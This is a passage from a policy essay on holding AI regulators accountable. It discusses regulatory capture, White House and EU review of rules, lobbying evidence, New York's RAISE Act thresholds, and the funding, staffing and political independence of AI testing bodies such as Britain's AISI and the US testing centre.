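The Sentinel could demand any information it wanted from regulators and financial firms, and it would have to publish an assessment of financial regulation every year. It could not write rules, overrule an agency or fine a bank. Its senior staff would be well paid but could not take jobs in the industry for at least five years after leaving, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Who Will Regulate the Regulators* (2012). A regulator that has approved a risky practice may not want to admit its mistake, but the Sentinel would have no approvals of its own to defend.

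Suppose an AI regulator accepted a developer's claim that its model could not help a novice make a weapon. A Sentinel for AI could obtain the test transcripts and the regulator's notes, and report that the testers had stopped too early. It could also uncover a result the developer had withheld from the regulator, if it knew what to ask for. To do either, it would need technical staff as skilled as the regulator's.

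Howard Davies, who chaired Britain's financial regulator until 2003, saw value in published outside assessments, because an agency finds it hard to announce that it is doing a bad job. But in *Comments on Ross Levine's paper "The governance of financial regulation"*, he objected that experts can't determine what the public interest is. Before the financial crisis, many people thought that risky mortgages served the public because they helped poor families buy homes. An AI Sentinel would have the same difficulty deciding whether a safer model was worth a year's delay. It would do better to assess only whether the evidence supported the regulator's and the developer's claims.

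Davies also doubted that politicians would fund a highly paid public body that barely answered to them, and suggested that a charitable foundation might fund a private one. But a private Sentinel would have no legal right to demand information, which was the public version's only power.

He also blamed the crisis less on capture than on groupthink. Regulators, central bankers and politicians had all believed that markets would correct themselves. Economists staffing a Sentinel in 2005 might easily have believed it too.

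### Lending respectability to a bad decision

A board can also make a captured regulator harder to challenge. An agency that has already decided to accept a developer's claim could appoint friendly experts, show them selected evidence, and present their approval as independent science. Without a board, the agency would at least have to defend the decision as its own.

The vaccine panel shows how this could happen. Doctors, schools and insurers had long relied on its recommendations, and it kept its name and official role when its members changed. But by August 2025 Bill Cassidy, the Republican senator whose committee oversees the health department, was warning that any recommendations from the panel's next meeting would be "lacking legitimacy". He could say so because the dismissals had been public and the government had announced which vaccines were up for a vote.

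Publicity therefore helps outsiders recognise a compromised board, but it doesn't restore the advice they have lost. Before relying on an AI board's approval, outsiders should know whether its members saw the full test results and could choose their own questions, and whether any disagreed.

Legal protection also has to cover a board's duties and members, as well as its existence. Trump's 2025 order left the reactor committee with its basic reviews because Congress had written them into law. Federal law also requires the EPA to have its two boards, but three administrations in a row removed their members.

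## The case for independent review of rules

An advisory board can question the evidence, but the regulator still writes the rule, and a developer's doubtful claim can end up in it as a cost estimate, a definition or an exemption. Under independent review, a body that didn't write the rule checks whether the evidence supports it.

### How the White House reviews a rule

Researchers have studied the US Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) more than most reviewers. It is part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). President Reagan put it in charge of reviewing rules in 1981, and presidents of both parties have kept the system.

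An agency drafts a proposed rule. If the rule is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, the agency estimates its costs and benefits. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) decides whether the rule is significant enough to review. If so, its analysts examine the draft and any estimates, ask other agencies for their views, and check that the rule fits the president's priorities. The agency then publishes the proposal, collects public comments, revises the text, and sends OIRA the final draft for another review.

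OIRA can clear a draft, ask for changes or return it. It can't formally force an agency to change a rule, but it can delay it, so agencies usually do what OIRA suggests. President Clinton's 1993 executive order gave OIRA 90 days to review a draft, with one possible extension of 30 days, according to JD Supra's *OIRA Memo on Agency Deregulation*. OIRA completed 450 reviews in 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*.

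For decades these reviews left out independent agencies, which Congress had partly shielded from the president. In February 2025 President Trump ordered those agencies to submit their significant rules too (Federal Register, 2025). The order's stated aim is presidential "supervision and control of the entire executive branch". That May, OIRA completed its first review of a Federal Communications Commission rule since 1982. The nuclear regulator must now submit its rules and guidance as well (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026).

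Even if Congress set up an independent AI regulator, the White House could still review its draft rules through the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). OIRA is independent of the agency that wrote a rule, but it answers to the president.

### Brussels and London

The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, whose members include Commission officials and outside experts, examines impact assessments, the documents in which officials compare policy options before the Commission proposes a law. If the board gives a negative opinion, officials normally have to redo the assessment and resubmit it, although the Commission's political leaders can decide to go ahead anyway.

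Britain created its Regulatory Policy Committee in 2009. This panel of outside experts judges whether a department's evidence and analysis are good enough, and leaves the policy itself to ministers. It can publicly call an assessment unfit for purpose, but it can't block a rule.

OIRA has more influence over policy than the European and British bodies, because it can press an agency to rewrite the text. Those bodies mostly judge the analysis, so a bad policy could pass their review if its assessment is thorough. But lobbyists also have less to ask of them, because their job is narrower.

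### Before adoption, after adoption, and the science in between

All three bodies review rules before adoption, when officials can still change them fairly easily. Their reviewers tend to be generalists, who can notice that a benefit estimate depends entirely on one study but may not be able to tell whether the study is any good.

Scientific peer review is meant to deal with this. Specialists examine the study or model behind a rule, and an agency can recruit them for one job without a standing advisory board. The specialists wouldn't normally decide whether the rule was worth its cost.

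Legislators can also schedule a review after adoption to compare what officials predicted with what happened. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to check some of the law's lists every year but evaluate the whole law only every four years, starting in 2029. That is slow for AI. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated, it would increase about 1,000-fold between full evaluations.

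California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the state's technology department to recommend every year, starting in 2027, whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers.

### Why a generalist may be harder to capture

In *Regulatory Review, Capture, and Agency Inaction*, the law professors Livermore and Revesz (2013) argue that reviewing rules centrally can protect against regulatory capture. They summarise their reasons in *The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review*, published in The Regulatory Review.

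A company that deals with the same specialised agency for years has good reason to cultivate its officials. OIRA reviews rules on subjects as different as pesticides and pensions, so a friend there is less useful to any one industry. OIRA also consults other agencies, whose staff have different loyalties and interests. Presidents have traditionally appointed OIRA heads who know regulation well but have few ties to particular interest groups.

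Livermore and Revesz also see cost-benefit analysis as a protection, because it has accepted professional standards and counts effects on everyone. A common standard makes special pleading easier to spot. Suppose a developer told an AI regulator that a yearly audit would cost the company $50 million. A reviewer who had seen hundreds of such estimates would ask for a breakdown, and might find that Brundage and colleagues put a moderate-level audit at $1 million or more. The developer would then have to explain the difference, though it might have a good reason for it.

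The argument that generalist reviewers are harder to capture is weaker for AI. A trucking firm cares about a few agencies' rules, but the largest AI developers have interests in energy, copyright, employment, export controls and defence. A good relationship with OIRA could help them in all of these areas. If one of them captured the reviewer, it would also gain influence over every agency whose rules OIRA reviews.

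The common standard doesn't apply to most rules either. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, collected 1,526 final rules that OIRA reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. About 82% were not economically important enough to require a formal cost-benefit analysis.

Livermore and Revesz acknowledge a more basic flaw: OIRA looks almost entirely at what agencies do rather than what they fail to do. An industry that has captured its regulator may want no rule, in which case OIRA has no draft to review. This matters a great deal in AI, where most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about weak or absent rules.

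Anyone can petition a federal agency to write a rule. Under their solution, OIRA would review petitions that the agency had denied or left unanswered. A watchdog group could, for example, petition for mandatory tests of a dangerous ability and supply the evidence itself. OIRA would not have to search the whole government for missing rules, and agencies would keep some freedom to set their own priorities.

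Companies can file petitions too, so they might come to dominate this route. Walters (2019) followed every petition to three agencies from 2000 to 2016 and found little evidence of outright capture, although businesses may take part more than public interest groups and individuals. That is mildly encouraging, but OIRA might handle petitions differently from those agencies.

### The rules that reviewers miss

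Revesz, who later ran OIRA under President Biden, had criticized it much more harshly seven years earlier. In *Centralized Oversight of the Regulatory State*, Bagley and Revesz (2006) saw no reason to think that OIRA's place in the White House would protect it from the pressures that distort other agencies. They argued that its reviews were biased against regulation, whichever party held power.

The bias starts with OIRA asking only whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 million and brings $30 million in benefits, while a stricter version would cost $20 million and bring $60 million. The stricter rule's net benefit is $20 million higher, but a reviewer who asks only that question will approve the weaker one. Bagley and Revesz call this a one-way ratchet, because review can loosen rules but rarely tightens them.

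A 2003 report by Congress's audit office identified 17 rules that the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) had significantly changed in a year. Fourteen came from the EPA. OIRA removed or delayed parts of six of these, steered four towards cheaper options, and sent three back for new calculations. It made none of them stricter. Agencies can also anticipate the review and write a weaker rule from the start, which a count of changes would miss.

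OIRA was more lenient with deregulation. In 2002 the EPA relaxed its rules on when old power plants and factories had to install modern pollution controls, and claimed that this would improve the environment. It relied heavily on anecdotes from four industry groups. OIRA, as the independent reviewer, asked for a fuller cost-benefit analysis, but let the change through without one when the EPA said it lacked the data. The EPA's own inspector general later concluded that the change lacked adequate scientific support.

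OIRA did try to encourage new rules. From 2001 it sent agencies "prompt letters", including one that urged the FDA to act on trans fats. But it sent only 14 in about four years, and some of them suggested cutting rules. Its 22 reviewers handled roughly 600 rules a year, or about one every two weeks each, which left little time to look for problems that needed new rules.

Delay added to the bias, because an agency had to wait for clearance to issue a new rule but needed no approval to go without one. Bagley and Revesz report that OIRA under Reagan and the first President Bush used delay to stifle expensive rules.

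Since 2025, official policy has given deregulation a faster route. An OIRA memo that October set presumptive limits of 28 days for reviewing deregulatory actions and 14 days for reviewing repeals of rules that are unlawful on their face. The memo also presumptively waives various kinds of analysis for deregulation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025). The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2025) reports that a separate order requires agencies to eliminate ten existing regulations for every new one.

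Americans for Prosperity's *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results* reports that OMB counted 646 deregulatory actions and five regulatory ones in 2025. The group welcomes these figures, and a president elected to cut regulation is entitled to try. But a decision to repeal a rule can rest on a false claim as easily as a decision to write one, and a reviewer with 14 days and no analysis will probably miss it.

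### A second door for lobbyists

A company that fails to persuade an agency can try again at OIRA, which meets with any group that asks to discuss a rule under review. Since 1993, OIRA has had to keep a public log of these meetings.

Haeder and Yackee tested whether lobbying was associated with changes to rules. They compared the final draft that each agency sent to OIRA with the version it later published, using software that ignored small changes in punctuation and formatting. Agencies had dealt with public comments before sending these drafts, so later changes probably came from OIRA's review.

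Groups had lobbied OIRA on only 126 of the 1,526 rules. Missing data left 119, which the main analysis compared with one another, adjusting for the possibility that lobbyists had picked unusual rules. The median lobbied rule changed by 11%, and one changed by 86%. Each additional group that lobbied was associated with about 0.6 percentage points more change, or roughly 12 points for 20 more groups. Five more professional lobbying firms were associated with about 10 points more change.

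Each meeting attended only by industry groups was associated with 2.3 points more change. The estimate for meetings attended only by public interest groups was higher, at 5 points, but it was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 11. These groups might have no influence at OIRA, or more per meeting than industry, so the results don't really establish Haeder and Yackee's conclusion that public interest groups don't seem to have the same influence.

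Industry's clearer advantage is in attendance. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* reports that 65% of participants in the meetings it studied represented regulated industries, while only 12% represented public interest groups. The center is an advocacy organisation, but these figures are simple counts. The center also found that 12% of the reviews that involved lobbying lasted longer than the 120-day maximum.

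Haeder and Yackee stress that they found an association, which may not be causal. Controversial rules could both attract lobbyists and need more rewriting. Their measure also doesn't record whether a change weakened a rule. In one of their examples, though, a drug industry group asked OIRA to delay a rule affecting a common asthma drug, and the published version gave that drug an extra year. No public interest group had lobbied on the rule.

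Steinzor (2012) concludes that the president should stop White House review of individual rules. That would remove lobbyists' second chance to influence a rule, but they could still lobby the agency that writes it. An AI reviewer could instead publish the draft before and after its review, along with every document a developer gave it. Outsiders could then see which requests had made it into the text.

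### Testing New York's $500 million line

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The revenue threshold is a good example of what a reviewer could test, although OIRA could not review this law because it reviews only federal agencies' rules.

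A reviewer would start with which developers the rules cover. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold at $100 million in computing spending to train frontier models. The governor then negotiated a change to a threshold based on revenue. The two thresholds cover different companies, as four hypothetical developers show.

| Developer | Revenue | Training spending | Over $500 million revenue? | Over $100 million revenue? | Over $100 million training spending? |
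|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company | $20 billion | $5 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company selling through a cloud partner | $600 million, or $420 million after the partner's share | $300 million | Depends on the accounting | Yes | Yes |
| Well-funded start-up with no product | $0 | $2 billion | No | No | Yes |
| Small company | $150 million | $60 million | No | Yes | No |

Lowering the revenue threshold to $100 million would cover the small company, but no revenue threshold would cover the start-up with no product, even if it had trained the most dangerous model of the four. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford to comply, but a poor one to what its models can do.

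Next, the reviewer would ask who supplied the figures. Many developers are private and don't publish full accounts, so the state may depend on their own numbers. The company that sells through a cloud partner is above the threshold only if it counts everything customers pay, rather than just the share it keeps. A reviewer would want the law to specify which figure to use, and would ask who suggested the wording. An established company might favour a low threshold that burdens its rivals, while a company just above the threshold would prefer a higher one.

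Finally, the reviewer would estimate the effect of moving the threshold for which developers a rule covers. The estimate should include only the developers that the move adds or removes, because the largest companies are covered either way. Suppose compliance would cost a small company $2 million a year, and a serious incident with its model would do $1 billion of damage. Covering the company would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of such an incident by at least 0.2 percentage points.

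An economist could easily do the arithmetic but couldn't judge whether 0.2 points is realistic. That depends on what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, so the reviewer would need the developer's test results and someone able to check them.

### The reviews that AI rules have had

Much of American AI policy falls outside this kind of review. The main laws on frontier developers come from the states, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so no agency had to send OIRA an analysis of either. California's privacy agency did have to submit its rules on automated decision-making to the state's Office of Administrative Law, which approved them in September 2025. That office checks whether a rule is clear, necessary and within the agency's legal powers, but it doesn't test claims about AI models.

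The EU's AI Act had a more demanding review at the start. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave the Commission's first impact assessment a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020, and approved a substantially revised version the following March. But the Commission's proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and national governments added these in later negotiations, and the board doesn't review their amendments.

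Those amendments included a threshold for the computing power used to train a model, above which developers have extra duties. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues described industry attempts to raise the compute thresholds, which would have narrowed the definition of an advanced model. The board never examined whether the final threshold was set at the right level.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act, including a delay to its rules for high-risk systems. It published a supporting staff document but no full impact assessment, so the board didn't review the changes. The Commission had needed two attempts to satisfy the board when it first proposed the law, so it faced more scrutiny for that than for proposing to loosen it. Bagley and Revesz described the same imbalance in Washington.

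The EU's data protection bodies published a joint opinion on the proposal in January 2026. They supported simplifying the law but objected in particular to the Commission's plan to stop requiring developers to list in a public register any systems in sensitive fields that the developers themselves had judged not to be high-risk.

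## Can governments hire, keep and protect technical staff?

Audits, advisory boards and reviews of rules all depend on a few officials who can tell a thorough test from a weak one. Pessimists doubt that governments can recruit such people, keep them once they know the work, or protect them from politicians. Optimists reply that Britain has already hired more than 100. Each side can cite an institution as evidence, because CAISI, the American testing centre, has had a much worse year than Britain's AISI.

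### Pay, slow hiring and politics

US federal salaries top out at around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. The institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, says this is a fraction of what companies offer even median AI talent. It also describes federal hiring as slow and bureaucratic, which is a problem in a field that changes within months.

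Staff who do join may soon leave for AI companies. A few years of testing rival companies' models makes an evaluator more valuable to all of them, and when the evaluator leaves, the government loses someone who knows which tests were too easy. The prospect of a job at one of these companies could also make an evaluator reluctant to embarrass a future employer.

Politicians can undo years of recruitment in weeks. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) recounts that the Biden administration's "AI Talent Surge" had brought 250 AI practitioners into government by October 2024. In January 2025 the Trump administration turned the US Digital Service, a team of government technologists, into the Department of Government Efficiency. About 40 of the team's staff lost their jobs the next month, and another 21 resigned in protest. In March the government closed 18F, a group that built software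 for federal agencies.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. In February 2025 the administration planned to dismiss 497 of NIST's probationary employees, and Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the cuts would gut the testing centre. In March the administration dismissed only about 70 people across NIST. But probationary employees are mostly recent hires and are easier to dismiss, so most people hired in a recruitment drive would be vulnerable to the next round of cuts.

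Frazier argues that even a president who wants faster AI development needs NIST's technical staff, because the agency mostly carries out policies that others have set. He is responding to the argument that the cuts could speed up AI development by removing staff who take a cautious approach to it. He also expects experts who were thinking of joining the government to reconsider because of concerns about job security.

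### Why people take the job anyway

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has attracted people who could earn more elsewhere. Its chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. AISI describes itself as a start-up in government. It offers researchers priority use of more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities, and early access to several rival companies' models, which they couldn't get by working for one developer.

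It also pays much more than an ordinary civil service job. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of a standard salary and an allowance for technical talent. Developers pay far more, but some people evidently accept the lower pay.

The American centre has some of the same attractions. It has offices in San Francisco and Washington, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest-researcher arrangements as well as normal federal jobs. The Next Web reports that the centre had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that companies never released. When the AI researcher Collin Burns agreed to run the centre in 2026, he left Anthropic, gave up valuable stock and moved across the country.

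Public service won't attract everyone a government needs, and some willing people can't apply. CAISI employs only US citizens, which rules out many researchers at American AI companies. People who accept a large pay cut to test dangerous models may worry about AI more than most people do, and a government that doesn't share their worry may distrust them.

### Three testing bodies compared

The EU's AI Office employs technical staff too. The figures for the three are not quite like for like.

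| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £66 million a year (June 2026), plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year (November 2026) | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (June 2026) | About 28 affordable on $10 million, with nothing left for computing | More than 125 in all roles (2025) |
| Pay | £65,000 to £145,000 for technical staff (2025) | About $195,000 for a typical technical post (2025 scale) | EU contract-staff scales for many specialists |
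| Stability | Interim director (June 2026) | Two directors gone and an acting one in place (November 2026) | Fixed-term contracts for many specialists |

The European figure includes lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators, so it is a poor guide to how many people can run a test. When the Commission announced the office's structure in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff. It recruited the office's first technology specialists as contract agents, whose posts in the Commission normally last no more than six years. This brings in new people regularly, but the office also has to replace evaluators just when their experience may make them most attractive to developers.

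AISI's £66 million a year is about $89 million at the October 2026 exchange rate, or nearly nine times CAISSI's allocation. The institute gives some of it out as research grants. The additional £120 million comes from a package that the government announced on 23 October, before its budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The extra money would raise the institute's yearly funding by £40 million, to £106 million, if spread over three years, or by £24 million if spread over five.

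None of these figures measures turnover. A body with 100 technical staff could have lost hardly anyone in three years or replaced half of them, and its headcount would be the same. AISI's headcount is therefore much stronger evidence against the pessimists' doubts about hiring than against their doubts about retention.

### What $10 million buys

Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research in the 2026 fiscal year, but only up to $10 million of that was for the testing centre, according to Federal Budget IQ. The centre also had a $10 million government loan spread over two years, so the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that it had about $15 million to spend in 2026.

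IFP estimates the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. It multiplies a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs. At that rate, $10 million pays for 28 people and no computing. The Next Web reports that the centre has "200-odd staff", but that many would cost about $70 million a year, so that figure is probably wrong unless other agencies lent most of those staff.

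Computing can use up the same money just as quickly. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes how the company's Mythos Preview model found an attack on HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures. The work cost about $100,000 in usage. A budget of $10 million would pay for 100 runs on that scale, with nothing left to hire staff to read the results.

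A centre has to pay for outside contracts and computing as well as staff. IFP suggests adding 10% to staff costs for overheads, then setting aside 10% of the total for outside contracts and 8% for computing. Those proportions give roughly the following for three possible budgets.

| Yearly budget | Staff | Money for computing | Runs on the scale of the HAWK attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (current allocation) | 22 | $0.7 million | 7 |
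| $28 million (White House request for 2027) | 62 | $1.9 million | 19 |
| $84 million (IFP's full estimate) | 185 | $5.7 million | 57 |

Most tests cost far less than the HAWK attack. But some abilities show up only in expensive runs, and seven such runs a year would allow only one or two for each of several leading developers. Developers could give testers free usage, but would then control how thoroughly the government could test.

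Few people in Washington dispute that the centre needs more funding. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a House hearing in January 2026 that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop reported. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman sponsoring a bill to make the centre permanent, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The White House asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million for the 2027 fiscal year (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by 14% overall, which would give other parts of the institute good reason to resent the centre's increase.

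In November the centre still had $10 million a year. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September, listed all six of the centre's teams as "not hiring at this time". Their work includes chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks and the assessment of frontier models. Whatever the reason for the freeze, we can't tell whether skilled people would take these jobs until the centre starts hiring again.

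### CAISSI's year

Burns was director for four days in April 2026. The White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report relayed by MeriTalk. The company was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to let the government use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk.

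The Commerce Department gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided on a different direction. By the department's account, it chose his replacement while he was still going through the paperwork for new staff. The accounts differ on who made the decision and why, but either would discourage other researchers who are considering giving up shares for a government post.

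Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, replaced him. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). A week earlier, Trump had signed the executive order that set up classified tests.

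Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected later that month. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he accepted that leading models raise security concerns, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre had usefully exposed flaws in Chinese models. He asked that the centre be allowed to publish "to the extent possible". He addressed the letter to two White House officials, Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and only copied in the commerce secretary.

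The halt did not cover everything. The centre still published its assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. The assessment was useful, but an agency that publishes only on foreign rivals doesn't help the public check American developers' claims.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). In the meantime, Arvind Raman, who had been NIST's director for less than three weeks, took over.

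In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This suggests that developers do not always want weak examiners, although a company might also support the centre because it prefers one federal tester to 50 state regulators.

In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. By 8 November, ABC News reported, two former officials were describing an informal arrangement in which the centre's leaders reported to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent director.

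### Closer to the president

The administration defends the move by arguing that testers should work near the people who use their results. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for it. Others argue that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It had attracted little money where it was. A warning about a dangerous model also does little good if it takes weeks to reach someone who can act on it.

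Critics worry that the White House could alter findings to suit the technology industry. Nobody has publicly documented a case of this at CAISI, but outsiders couldn't detect one while the reports stay unpublished.

Britain's example suggests that closeness to a country's leader isn't the main problem. AISI sits inside a government department, and its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser. It still publishes results on American, British and Chinese companies' models, and has published an embarrassing account of its own failed containment. A prime minister could presumably stop this at any time, so AISI has so far relied on prime ministers' restraint, whereas CAISSI needed protection.

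### The office Congress stopped paying for

The Office of Technology Assessment, an earlier American body, had much stronger protection. Congress created it by law in 1972 to give members technical advice from outside the president's agencies and industry. It produced about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. For each major study, its staff assembled a panel of outside experts and interested parties, analysed the evidence, and set out the options, usually without recommending one.

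A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw the office and appointed its director for a six-year term. The president could not dismiss the director or move the staff. This independence mattered in 1984, when the office published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. Carter concluded that the prospect of a near-perfect defence was too remote to base policy on. The office stood by the paper when the Pentagon wanted it withdrawn.

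In its last years the office employed around 200 people and cost about $22 million a year (well over $40 million in today's money), or about one dollar in every 70,000 that the federal government spent. After Republicans won both houses in the 1994 elections, they promised to cut Congress's own spending. The office was easy to cut, and it was closed in 1995. Critics complained that its studies often took more than a year, by which time Congress might already have voted, and that other agencies could do the same work. Some conservatives also thought it leaned left.

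The office is good evidence that a government can keep capable technical staff for two decades and let them contradict a president. It also shows that a founding law doesn't guarantee an office's survival. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so the office still legally exists, but it has no funding. Its bipartisan board protected its reports from one party's pressure but couldn't stop a new majority from taking away its budget.

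The office's work was in one respect easier to protect than an AI testing centre's. The office mostly analysed evidence that others had collected, and its reports served members of Congress who could ask for more. An AI testing centre also needs computing power and developers' cooperation, so a hostile government could weaken it without closing it.

### Paying above the scale

Higher pay is the most direct answer to the pessimists. NIST can already pay senior scientists above the ordinary ceiling, and IFP thinks team leaders will need such pay. Congress has gone further for financial regulators because they were losing staff to the firms they supervised. It has let the main banking agencies set their own pay scales since 1989, and the Securities and Exchange Commission since 2002.

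Higher salaries don't help much without a larger budget. If each evaluator cost $700,000 rather than $350,000, $10 million would pay for 14 people instead of 28. A few excellent evaluators might be worth the higher salaries, since one person who spots a badly designed test can prevent a false conclusion, but they couldn't cover biology, cyberattacks and model behaviour for every major release.

Pay also can't fix what happened to Burns, who had accepted the salary.

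### Fellows and borrowed staff

Governments can borrow people they can't afford to hire. US agencies can bring in staff from universities and some non-profits for a limited time, and can borrow employees from other agencies at no charge. IFP regards these arrangements as stopgaps. They are fast, and a researcher who would never join the civil service might agree to a year in Washington, but the agency loses the expertise when the year ends.

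Borrowed staff may also have divided loyalties. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with financial and personal ties to leading AI developers, had funded fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed the fellows, denied that its funders influenced the placements. Even if they had no influence, officials who read a fellow's advice should know who funded the fellow.

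The proposed EPIC Act would create a charitable foundation to support NIST, including through large fellowship programmes. IFP favours it because charities and companies could pay for work that federal money can't easily cover. But AI companies could then fund some of the people who test their models, which would create a conflict of interest. The foundation could reduce this risk by pooling donations and keeping donors out of the selection of fellows and projects, but it would be safer to pay core evaluators from public funds.

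### Rules for people who come and go

Federal law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on specific matters they handled, and senior officials generally can't lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. But an evaluator can still take a job at a developer the day after leaving and help it prepare for the tests they used to run.

A longer ban would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but might put people off joining. The five years proposed for senior staff of the Sentinel, the watchdog for financial regulators, would be longer than most frontier models stay in use, so an evaluator who sat out that long would come back with badly outdated knowledge. A six-month ban on working for any developer whose models the person had tested seems more realistic, and the government could pay their salary during it. At CAISSI's typical salary,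 that would cost about $98,000, slightly less than the HAWK attack cost.

The government could require recruits from industry to sell their shares and stay out of decisions about their former employer. This works well for ordinary staff, since a former Anthropic researcher could still test models from OpenAI or Google. It is more awkward for a director, who would have to hand over decisions about one of the most important companies. But barring everyone who recently worked at a frontier developer would exclude many of the people who know how to check one.

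### A law, a fixed term and a duty to publish

CAISI has no founding statute. Obernolte's proposal would make it a permanent unit of NIST, so that an administration couldn't abolish it through a reorganisation alone. Britain's AISI has no founding statute either. The British government planned a bill that would have made it an arm's-length body, further from ministers' control, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. In June 2026 it was still part of a ministry.

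Permanence alone would have done little for CAISSI in 2026, when it existed all year but lost two directors and most of its public voice. A useful law would also specify who appoints the director, for how long, and on what grounds anyone can dismiss them. A five-year term would outlast a presidential one, but as the EPA's advisers found, a term offers no protection if the president can end it early. Strong protection would also make a poor director hard to remove.

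A specific legal duty could help most with publication. The administration has already resisted a more general one. After a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, it reached an agreement in September with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, but later declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

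A law could require the centre to publish a short notice within, say, 60 days of each evaluation, naming the model, the type of test, the computing budget and the main conclusion. Security officials could keep dangerous details secret, but the centre would have to disclose that it had withheld something and send the full version to a committee of Congress. If the conclusion itself was sensitive, such as a finding that a widely available model can break into a particular kind of system, the public would still know that a test had taken place, and legislators from both parties could read the result.

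This wouldn't stop a president from leaving the centre without staff. It would make the damage easier to see, because the notices would stop.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Hiring data could test the disagreement about pay. If Congress granted the $28 million request, CAISSI could start hiring and publish how many qualified people applied, how many refused an offer, and how many of those cited salary. If posts were still empty after a year of serious recruitment, that would support the pessimists. If the posts filled quickly, that would mean the budget had been the main obstacle.

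Judging staff retention requires data over a longer period. AISI and the EU's AI Office could each report how long technical staff stay, how many leave to work for a developer, and whether their replacements have comparable experience. An average stay of three years might be adequate if new staff overlapped with old ones and the tests were well documented, but it would be a serious problem if each departure left nobody who could run a particular test.

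Protection from political pressure is the hardest to measure, because an agency that never contradicts its government may be independent, afraid to disagree or in agreement. The clearest evidence of protection would be a published finding that embarrassed a developer the government favoured, followed by a year in which the agency kept its director, its budget and its permission to publish. CAISI's record since June is some evidence that governments can't protect their technical staff. AISI's record suggests that they can, but it has yet to work under a government that wanted it to stop.

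## Can claims be checked without a legal right of access?

A testing centre with excellent staff can still only test what a developer gives it. In Britain and the United States, developers share their models voluntarily. Supporters say this brings testers in early and gets them help from a company's engineers, whereas a legal demand would get them only the minimum that lawyers could agree on. Critics expect a tester to soften its findings if a company can withdraw its access.

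A legal right of access would help little in checking capability claims, because anyone can test those once a model is on sale. It could help much more with claims about risks, safeguards and conduct, since most of the evidence for those is inside the company.

### What officials can ask for

| Arrangement | What officials can get | Can a developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
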